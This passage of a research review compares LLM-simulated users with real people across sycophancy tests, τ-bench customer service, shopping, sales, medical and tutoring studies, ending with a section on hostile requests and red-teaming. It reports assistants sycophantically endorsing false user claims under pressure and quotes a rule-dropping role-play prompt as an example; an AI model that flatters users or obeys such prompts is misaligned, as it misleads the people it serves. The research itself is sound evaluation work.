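| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Incorrect challenge | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Correct endorsement | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Incorrect endorsement | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mainly object when the assistant disagrees with them, while Luna mainly objects when the assistant is wrong. Luna's average pushback was the same after a challenge as after an endorsement. When the assistant was right, Luna pushed back 5 points more after a challenge than after an endorsement, and when the assistant was wrong, it pushed back 9 points less. These effects cancel out in the average because the assistant was right in roughly three-quarters of cases.

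In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument. Luna, playing the same user, objected that the infinite delay only reflects the choice of coordinates, which refuted the claim it was supposed to hold. A model that read 20 such conversations for Huang found that Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10 of them and that no real user did.

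The size of the stance gap depends on what counts as pushback. After 21.2% of challenges, Luna wrote that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% for real users. The main analysis doesn't count these messages as pushback, but about half of a sample of 40 just insisted on the same request in different words. Counting 30% to 50% of them as pushback puts D between −0.08 and −0.05, and counting all of them gives +0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Luna's tendency to dispute errors remains even under the broadest definition.

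Showing Luna real users' replies to similar answers lowered its pushback rate to about 24%, closer to the real level, but the rate was still the same after challenges as after endorsements.

The study has other limits. All the conversations come from WildChat, and Huang could not assign challenges and endorsements at random. The two groups came from different selection procedures and differ in topic, date and length. In the largest batch from a single procedure, D was only −0.08. The main judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the simulators and belongs to the same family as Luna. On samples of 100 conversations, D was also negative with a Claude Opus judge, but it was +0.02 with a Claude Sonnet judge. Huang is the only author, and no person labelled the messages by the study's own rules. The real users' 20.5% applies only to clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, 8%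 to 10% of users pushed back.

### Frustration with a bad assistant

In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers avoided the selection problem by assigning the assistant at random. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with an experimental assistant and collected 4,146 conversations. Participants used a good assistant for about 80% of the tasks and a deliberately bad one for the rest. The bad one misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched with incomplete product information. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn.

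Satisfaction was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, while frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16. Participants also accepted fewer recommendations from the bad assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers built three simulators from Gemini models. One had only written instructions, one also saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and one was a trained user simulator. To test whether the simulators would react to a worse assistant, the researchers gave the last two human conversations with the good assistant only, then had them talk to the bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The simulator with only instructions mostly failed to adapt, although its prompt allowed it to quit if annoyed. In Google's shorter account of the work, also called *ConvApparel*,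 Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe this simulator as "unnaturally polite and patient".

None of the three simulators wrote convincingly like a person. A classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones gave the simulated ones an average score of 0.004, where 1 means certainly human. A simulator can still react in the same direction as real users even when its writing is easy to tell from a person's.

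However, the researchers compared only the frustration that a model judge could detect in the text. For human conversations, the judge's ratings correlated only weakly with participants' own (rank correlation 0.17). Ratings from other people who read the conversations matched participants' no better (0.12), though they agreed much more closely with the judge's (0.49). Users apparently don't express much of what they feel in the text, so a simulator that learns from transcripts can't learn it.

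The participants were also simulated users, since Google paid them to shop as if for themselves. Google told them the prototype might perform badly, so they may have been more patient than real shoppers.

### Customers who don't want to buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations in which people decided whether to spend their own money. An AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service chatted with parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

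Claude wrote the parent's next message at up to three points in each of 374 real conversations, using the chat so far and a profile of the parent. A model judge then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering a purchase (3) and deciding to buy (4).

| Customers and stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
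| Later did not buy: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Later did not buy: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Later bought: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Later bought: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

When Claude simulated customers, it made reluctant people seem interested. One real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked "How much?" Right after a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Claude didn't invent purchases, since non-buyers were in the deciding stage equally often in the simulated and real messages (4.3%). A sales agent that learned from these simulated customers would probably learn to pitch too much.

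On average, the simulated messages were 0.40 stages too keen for non-buyers and 0.09 stages too keen for buyers. Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. After that, the messages were 0.10 stages too keen for non-buyers and 0.19 stages not keen enough for buyers. The difference between the two groups' errors only fell from 0.30 to 0.29, and Chen concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem.

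That conclusion doesn't follow. Real customers know things that the chat may not reveal, such as whether they can afford the service, and these affect both their next message and whether they pay. The simulator has only the chat and a profile. Even if it perfectly reproduced the mix of replies at each point, it would seem too keen compared with customers who later declined and too reluctant compared with those who later paid. The instructed simulator shows this pattern. If we weight the groups by their shares of the service's conversations (72% non-buyers and 28% buyers), the average error falls from about 0.31 stages to 0.02. The instruction may therefore have largely corrected the average, although the mix of stages could still be wrong.

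Chen's evidence comes from one service in one language, and no person checked the judge's labels. The study compares messages only at points where the real customer replied, and it measures reluctance but not whether simulated customers leave.

### Knowing when to leave

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models can predict when a user will leave a conversation. It used 735 WildChat conversations, each with eight exchanges, selected to cover different ways users disengage. A model read each conversation one exchange at a time and predicted whether the user would leave or continue. GPT-5.4 picked the right moment in 3.9% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. Choosing one of the eight exchanges at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

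GPT-5.4 had the user leave too early in 26% of conversations and Gemini in 59%, so excessive patience was not always the models' main error. Simulators that keep chatting when they write the user's messages may therefore behave quite differently when asked directly whether the user would quit.

Jeong and colleagues also tried to make a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, more like a user by changing its internal activity. They had it reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant, and calculated the average difference between its internal states in the two roles. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model ran made its messages shorter and more casual. At the strongest setting, it also raised the share of early departures from 48% to 67%. But the timing of departures hardly improved. The model picked the right moment 4.4% of the time both without the change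 and at the strongest setting, and at most 5.9% of the time at weaker settings.

### Knowing too much

A person who asks a question often doesn't know the answer, but a model that plays this person may know it. The simulated user can then ask unusually precise questions, understand any explanation and notice mistakes that a novice would miss.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken to measure a related problem. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes. The pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The more capable GPT and Gemini models scored higher than the weaker ones from the same companies, so they were less realistic as pupils.

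Balog and Bakken then limited what the model could use by having it list at most four facts from the text and removing the text before it answered the questions. This reduced the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and the pupils from 28 percentage points to 4. But the simulated pupils often failed on different questions. Question difficulty for simulated and real pupils had a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. A tutor tested on these simulated pupils would see a realistic number of mistakes but explain things that real pupils don't need explained.

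Web searches show the knowledge problem more directly, because people choose their first search terms before they read any results. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote searches for people in 100 described situations. In one, a person was worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A human might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model's search included "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms a person would know only if they already had part of the answer.

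Ma and colleagues flagged terms that were prominent in relevant documents but appeared in neither the description nor any search people had written for the same situation. With ordinary instructions, 33.5% of the models' searches contained at least one such term. Telling the models to avoid unsupported terms reduced this to 20.7%. These figures are probably too high, because human annotators judged that only 45.5% of a sample of flagged terms would have required research. Another 22.7% were terms someone might know from personal experience.

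The problem probably varies by subject. Liu and colleagues compared what real and simulated users seemed to know and not know, and found a closer match in conversations about job applications than in those about general health.

Excess knowledge may also explain why Luna disputed false claims that it was supposed to believe. Huang told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Luna's pushback against incorrect endorsements fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but its pushback against incorrect challenges hardly changed (53.7% to 52.0%). If excess knowledge were the whole explanation and the instruction had limited it, both rates should have fallen. Luna may have followed only the part about agreement.

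### Simulated pressure in tests of sycophancy

Tests of sycophancy often check whether an assistant abandons a correct position when the user objects. How a simulator's habits affect such a test depends on how freely the simulator can react.

If left to react freely, Luna would put a realistic amount of pressure on an assistant that correctly contradicts it, because it pushes back 21.1% of the time, close to real users' 19.3%. But if the assistant flattered the user by endorsing a false claim, Luna would object 58% of the time and real users only 12%, so the assistant would get many chances to correct itself that real users wouldn't give it. Many of Luna's objections would also be right, so a test that counted every change of position as sycophancy would penalise good corrections.

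Benchmarks often remove this freedom. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user holds a false belief, is not allowed to concede and must bring a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. On 100 questions with a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the false claim in 25% of conversations by the fifth turn and in 65% by the twenty-fifth. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 51% and 97%. These figures include a few cases in which the model failed to state the correct position at the start. The rules prevent the simulator from correcting its own claim the way Luna did, but they don't ensure that it argues like someone who believes the claim.

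In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticise SPINE's conversations as near-continuous cross-examination. Their simulated user sends only five messages, follows a plan and reacts to the assistant's answers. The user accepts correction in the mildest scenarios and presses repeatedly in the most severe. These conversations are closer to ordinary ones, but the three levels of severity appear about equally often by design, so the overall failure rate isn't an estimate for real use.

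Fixed scripts make it easier to compare models because every model receives the same messages. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent the same scenes to 60 models and found that newer ones gave in less. But the wording of a script can greatly affect the results. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two people wrote 12 alternatives to a standard pressure script. Three small models gave in less often with the alternatives than with the standard script, by 13 to 29 percentage points on average.

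To estimate how often an assistant gives in during use, a tester also needs to know how often and for how long real users apply pressure. Anthropic looked for requests for personal guidance in a sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. According to ThePrint, users pushed back on Claude's analysis in 15% of these guidance conversations, including 21% of those about relationships and 7.9% of those about parenting. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback may not have caused the whole difference, because users push back more about relationships, where Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations overall.

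## People in place of the simulator

Many developers use simulated customers to test customer-service agents, assistants that can look up and change a company's records. One way to check such a test is to hire people to play the same customers and see whether the agent's results change. Two research groups did this in 2026, both using the benchmark τ-bench ("tau-bench").

### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, created an imaginary online shop and an imaginary airline. Each has a database, a written policy and software tools that the agent can use to read or change records. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. One of the retail tasks works like this:

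1. A language model, originally GPT-4, receives a script for a customer called Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The script adds that she is in debt, sad and "very brief".
2. The agent sees the policy but not the script. It has to find out what Mei wants, look up her order and work out what the policy allows.
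3. When the simulated customer considers the matter settled, it writes a stop marker and the conversation ends.
4. A program checks that the database matches the only correct outcome, in which Mei returns the bottle and exchanges nothing. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if it gets both the database and the amounts right.

The check is quick and needs no judge, but it can miss mistakes. For example, the agent would still pass if it returned the bottle without asking Mei for the confirmation the policy requires.

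The check also limits what kinds of customers the tasks can include. If a script didn't say how the customer wanted to pay, the simulator might choose a different method each time, and the final database would vary. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the scripts until each allowed only one outcome, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. The tasks can still be hard, but none of the customers are undecided about what they want, which removes one source of difficulty in the interaction.

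τ-bench also measures reliability. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%. All eight customers follow the same script and come from the same model, so they probably differ less than eight people would.

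Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated customer may reason badly or forget things, but suggest that this also reflects real users' wide range of skills. However, a simulator's mistakes aren't necessarily the ones people make.

### 451 people play the customer

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 US adults through Prolific to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, so the researchers could also compare participants with each other. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

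People wrote much shorter messages than the simulators. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 15.3% of their turns, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier identified the customer with just a name and a postcode, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, added that it had no order number, and finished in three turns.

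The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one, but worse with the four models trained for simulation or human-like behaviour, including UserLM-8b. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to these models' difficulty in following complex scripts rather than to greater realism.

An agreeable customer can also make the agent's job harder. In one airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. When the agent told GPT-4o, which was playing the customer, that its booking was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

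Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o gets 6.7 for short turns (1.0% and 29.0%) and 47.6 for politeness (49.0% and 15.3%). The index averages four groups of such scores with two other scores. One measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and the other measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people. For the success rate score, the researchers sorted tasks into five difficulty levels and averaged the gaps in success rate. The table gives this average gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

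| Customer | Index | Style | Sharing information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 92.7 | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 9.6 |
| UserLM-8b | 62.0 | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 8.1 |

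DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. UserLM-8b reacted to errors more like people than GPT-4o did, but it scored worse on most other measures. It put almost twice as many identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, in each turn as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Its training data was general conversations with ChatGPT, which contain few scripted returns and flight changes.

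The index treats rare and common behaviour alike. If people ask a clarifying question in 0.8% of turns and a simulator never does, the simulator scores 0 for that behaviour, even though the difference would hardly affect the agent. The measurements also rely on word lists and patterns, and those of reactions to errors include every turn, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the least human-like simulators, yet its gap in success rate was as small as the gap between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved most like people but predicted success less accurately. A tester who wants to predict an agent's success rate could therefore choose the wrong simulator by looking for realistic behaviour.

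Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix a simulator with better instructions. They told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 of the tasks.

| Measure | People | Standard instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
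| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns changing approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Gap in success rate (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and disclosed information more gradually, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed emotion less often, even though it was instructed to show frustration. Its index fell and its gap in success rate grew. This was one attempt with one model, so it doesn't show that prompting can't work.

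The participants also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these passing conversations were correct refusals, where the customer didn't get what they asked for. When participants approved a conversation that failed the check, the agent may have found another acceptable solution, or the participants may have missed an error that would have cost a real customer money. Neither the check nor the participants' ratings reliably measure whether a real customer would have got what they needed.

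### Is simulation simply easier?

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for agents. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a less uniform pattern. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the researchers first tried four models as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator can shift the success rate by about 9 percentage points, enough to make one agent look better than another if their developers used different simulators.

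For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each level. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks.

Simulated customers produced an average success rate of 50.0% on these 18 tasks, and US participants 45.2%. This difference of about 5 points hides larger ones. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every time with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. To summarise such differences, Seshadri and colleagues use the calibration error

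E = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For US participants, E was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the difference in average success. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average, but not in E.

The result for the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used the same five simulated runs to choose the tasks and to set the simulated success rate. A task that the agent really completes 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The hardest group probably includes some such tasks, which would seem easier in a new set of conversations, even with the same simulator. The same effect makes the easiest tasks look harder with people. But it doesn't easily explain the drop from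 60% to 39% on the middle tasks, because chance should affect them much less. That drop is better evidence of a real difference between people and the simulator, although it comes from only three tasks.

Calibration also varied between groups. The US sample consisted of White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

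| Participants | Age | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

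Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The gap grew from 8 percentage points among the youngest participants to 19 among those 55 or over, a group with only 22 AAVE speakers. The dialect gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant.

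These results show that one simulator can't represent everyone. A simulator that predicts 50% success for all customers will be about right on average for one US group and 11 points too high for the other. But the results don't show that dialect itself caused the agent to fail, because the two groups also differed in race and possibly in other ways. A direct test would give the agent the same requests in both dialects.

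Seshadri and colleagues also told the simulated customer to be less polite, which lowered the agent's success from 50.0% to 46.7%. This change reduced the calibration error by about 5 points for AAVE speakers, 6 for Indian participants and 4 for Kenyans, but increased it by 2 for speakers of Standard American English and 1 for Nigerians. Giving the customer a name typical of each country and a home city there reduced the error by 8 points for India, increased it by 9 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria.

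The researchers note that 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level when they reworded the politeness instruction, and conclude that difficulty depends on the prompt. Chance could also explain many of these changes. A task with a true success rate of 60% has only a 35% chance of succeeding exactly three times in five attempts, so most such tasks would change level even with the same prompt.

Together, the two studies suggest that simulated customers usually make agents look somewhat better on average, but not on every task or with every simulator. The size of the error depends on the simulator, the agent and the people used for comparison, so testers can't correct a result by subtracting a fixed number of points.

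### Paid participants are simulated users too

Both studies hired people to play assigned customer roles, so they compare two kinds of simulated user. Neither shows how the agent would perform with customers who have a real order to return.

Some features of role-play probably make the agent's success rate too high. Chen points out that assigning participants a goal also gives them the willingness to pursue it. A person told to book a flight never decides that the flight isn't worth the trouble. On the Pittsburgh bus line, too, the system completed a larger share of the recruits' calls than of the public's.

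Zhou and colleagues' quality control may have strengthened this effect. A model judge scored how well each participant played the role, including whether they made a reasonable effort to complete the task, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a sample of 51 conversations that one researcher also labelled, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher had found acceptable. Filtering removes careless participants, but may also remove some of the curt and impatient behaviour the study was meant to measure.

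Other features of having people play scripted customers make success less likely. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers, and the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. They take this as a sign that people are naturally ambiguous and follow instructions only partly. But a participant who misreads a script, or forgets that the customer wants the cheapest lamp, makes a mistake that a real customer is less likely to make. Real customers know what they want, though they may not know the order number or the shop's rules.

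Seshadri and colleagues also shaped the conversations by telling participants to open with a greeting and an email address, and to complete every request without inventing details. Their study therefore provides little evidence of how real customers would first describe a problem. These influences push the success rate in different directions, so it could be higher or lower with real customers than with participants.

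In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with real customers, using technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. They fine-tuned small models on about 88,000 conversations between customers and human support staff. Sixteen volunteers compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. The best small model, with half a billion parameters, was almost as convincing as the real customers. GPT-4o mini, which was given instructions but not fine-tuned, was the least realistic of the models the volunteers judged.

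GPT-4o mini, by contrast, rated its own simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and the real customers 4.52. Real conversations can be less coherent than invented ones, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better simulator.

A classifier could tell the small model's complete conversations, in which models had written both sides, from real ones 97.7% of the time. When the models wrote only a customer's next message in a real conversation, the classifier was right 77.9% of the time for the best small model and 92.9% for GPT-4o mini. Veyret and colleagues suggest that a classifier can detect statistical patterns across many conversations that people don't notice in a single one. The result for GPT-4o mini supports the finding that ordinary assistant models make unrealistic customers, but the researchers didn't measure whether an agent would succeed more often with such customers.

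### Planning holidays and choosing presents

The differences also appear outside customer service. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users. The tasks were to plan a trip or a meal, choose a present, or learn a skill. The human participants filled in a profile of their own habits and could ask for a different task if theirs was unrealistic for them. The tasks were still assigned, but these participants had more of their own preferences to draw on than those in the τ-bench study.

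| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per conversation | 4.44 | 3.82 |
| User tokens per exchange | 37 | 178 |
| Polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| No feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Promise to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

People more often developed a plan step by step, while simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at the start. On a scale from 0 to 2, simulated users rated the practical value of the advice almost 2 on average, while people rated it 1.57. Training an assistant on the simulated ratings would therefore do little to improve it.

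The study also found similarities between people and simulated users. Both usually covered the whole plan before going into detail, and a model judge rated nearly all the assistants' answers to both groups as highly useful. But people generally asked more specific questions than the simulated users, except when learning a skill. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who don't know a subject find it hard to ask a specific question about it. The simulated users didn't have this difficulty, which is another sign that they know too much.

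The comparison is imperfect because the simulated users talked only to GPT models and had 22 tasks, while people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models and had 79 different tasks. People usually gave no feedback, whether they talked to GPT models (76.5%) or others (68.6%). The differences in politeness and feedback between people and simulated users are too large for the choice of assistant to explain. The finding that people encountered more false information is less certain, partly because their assistants' answers were more than twice as long, and partly because participants judged their own conversations while outside annotators judged the simulated ones.

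### When simulators rank assistants well

A simulator with unrealistic manners may still show which assistant is better. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for this. In the study, 107 paid Mechanical Turk workers held 909 conversations with nine assistants, getting help with a mathematics problem or with writing a document such as an email or blog post. They chose the problem or topic themselves, answered preparatory questions if they were writing a document, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 at the end.

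The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user. With ordinary instructions and time to reason before each message, it averaged 90 words per message in mathematics, compared with 16 for people. They also had GPT-4o extract a profile from each human conversation, including message length, punctuation and how the person reacted to explanations. A simulator that followed the profile's interaction style averaged 24 words per message. For documents, a full profile reduced the average from 124 words to 58, compared with 33 for people.

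Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the assistants in the simulated conversations and compared its ratings with the workers'. They averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of ratings put the groups in the same order. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost less than 3% as much as a human one.

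These results are compatible with the τ-bench studies. A simulator that overstated every assistant's success rate by 10 points would still rank the assistants correctly, which may be enough for developers who only want to choose between two versions of a model.

But a correlation of 0.77 still allows mistakes, especially in comparing similar assistants. In the document task, the workers rated all the assistants about equally except for two small Phi-3 models, which they rated lower, so a simulator could achieve part of the correlation just by getting lower ratings for those two. The groups also combine assistants with levels of difficulty, so a simulator can gain some agreement by getting lower ratings on harder problems, which doesn't help anyone choose an assistant.

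Part of the error comes from the rating model rather than the simulator. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, its correlation with the workers' ratings was 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the people with the profile-based simulator therefore lowered the correlation by 0.06 for mathematics and 0.19 for documents. The simulator was a poorer substitute in the document task, which is open-ended and where users bring more of their own ideas.

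The method also needs existing human conversations. The profiles came from the same conversations that Dou and colleagues used for comparison, so the simulator had information about how each person behaved. A developer testing a new kind of service would have no such profiles. Because the workers were paid to take part, the ratings show that the simulator can match other recruited users, but not that it matches the public.

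Even a simulator that passes such checks can favour one assistant. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one selected agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four evaluation suites tested detected the problem. Such bias could arise in practice, because models can favour text from their own family, and developers may use one company's model as both the assistant and the simulated user.

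### Where medical advice gets lost

An Oxford trial used the same medical scenarios to test models alone, people using the models, and simulated patients using the models. Bean, Payne and colleagues released the study in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026. The trial used ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use their usual methods, such as a search engine.

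When the models received the full scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

Some information never reached the models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined, the participant's first message described only part of the problem. One participant, whose scenario pointed to gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pain, vomiting and a takeaway meal, but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as their answer.

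Participants' final answers also left out information that the models had given them. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. The models also suggested wrong conditions, and participants had to work out which suggestions to trust. Very roughly, the success rate fell by 30 points because of what participants and models failed to establish in conversation, and by another 30 because of how participants used the answers.

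The simulated patients received the same scenarios, with instructions to use everyday language, keep messages short and avoid medical knowledge. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. A developer testing a medical assistant with them would have seen that conversation made the models less effective, but would have greatly underestimated the loss. Much of the loss occurred when people had to choose among the models' suggestions, whereas the instructions addressed how patients write.

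The trial's participants were also playing assigned roles and using models from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but people could still pick the wrong suggestion. A real patient can say where it hurts without consulting a text, and has more reason to read the answer carefully. But fear or pain could make it harder to describe symptoms or follow advice. *How sensitive do we want AI to be* (2026), another study of medical conversations conducted online, acknowledges that the low stakes may have weakened participants' emotional responses.

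## Hostile requests

The simulated customers and patients described so far wanted legitimate help. Developers also need hostile requests, to train assistants to refuse them and to test whether they do. Developers can pay people to play attackers, have models write the requests, or search logs for real ones.

### Four meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers call a request adversarial for at least four different reasons. Each of these invented requests has one of the features without the others.

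| Feature | Request |
|---|---|
| Sensitive subject | "What are the early signs of carbon monoxide poisoning?" |
| Harmful intent | "Please write ten five-star reviews of my café, each from a different customer." |
| Disguised wording | "You're a pirate who obeys no rules. Tell me how to bake bread." |
| Rudeness or pressure | "WRONG AGAIN, you useless machine. Add up the column properly." |

Only the request for fake reviews is hostile, and it is also the only one that contains the word "please". Some requests only appear to be about a sensitive subject. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "How to kill a Python process?" to explain needless refusals.

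Some datasets separate the features that can make a request hostile, while others merge them. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts prompts by both subject and intent, with a separate label for dual-use requests, which can serve good or bad ends. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test in which every message is angry or insulting but concerns a real task. By contrast, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines four public collections in which "malicious" sometimes means a harmful instruction and sometimes an attempt to override the assistant's instructions.

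### Paid testers, models and logs

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to make an assistant behave badly. They produced 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and some saved time by putting new words into the same template. Paid work has since grown. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges, though not all of this was red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults).

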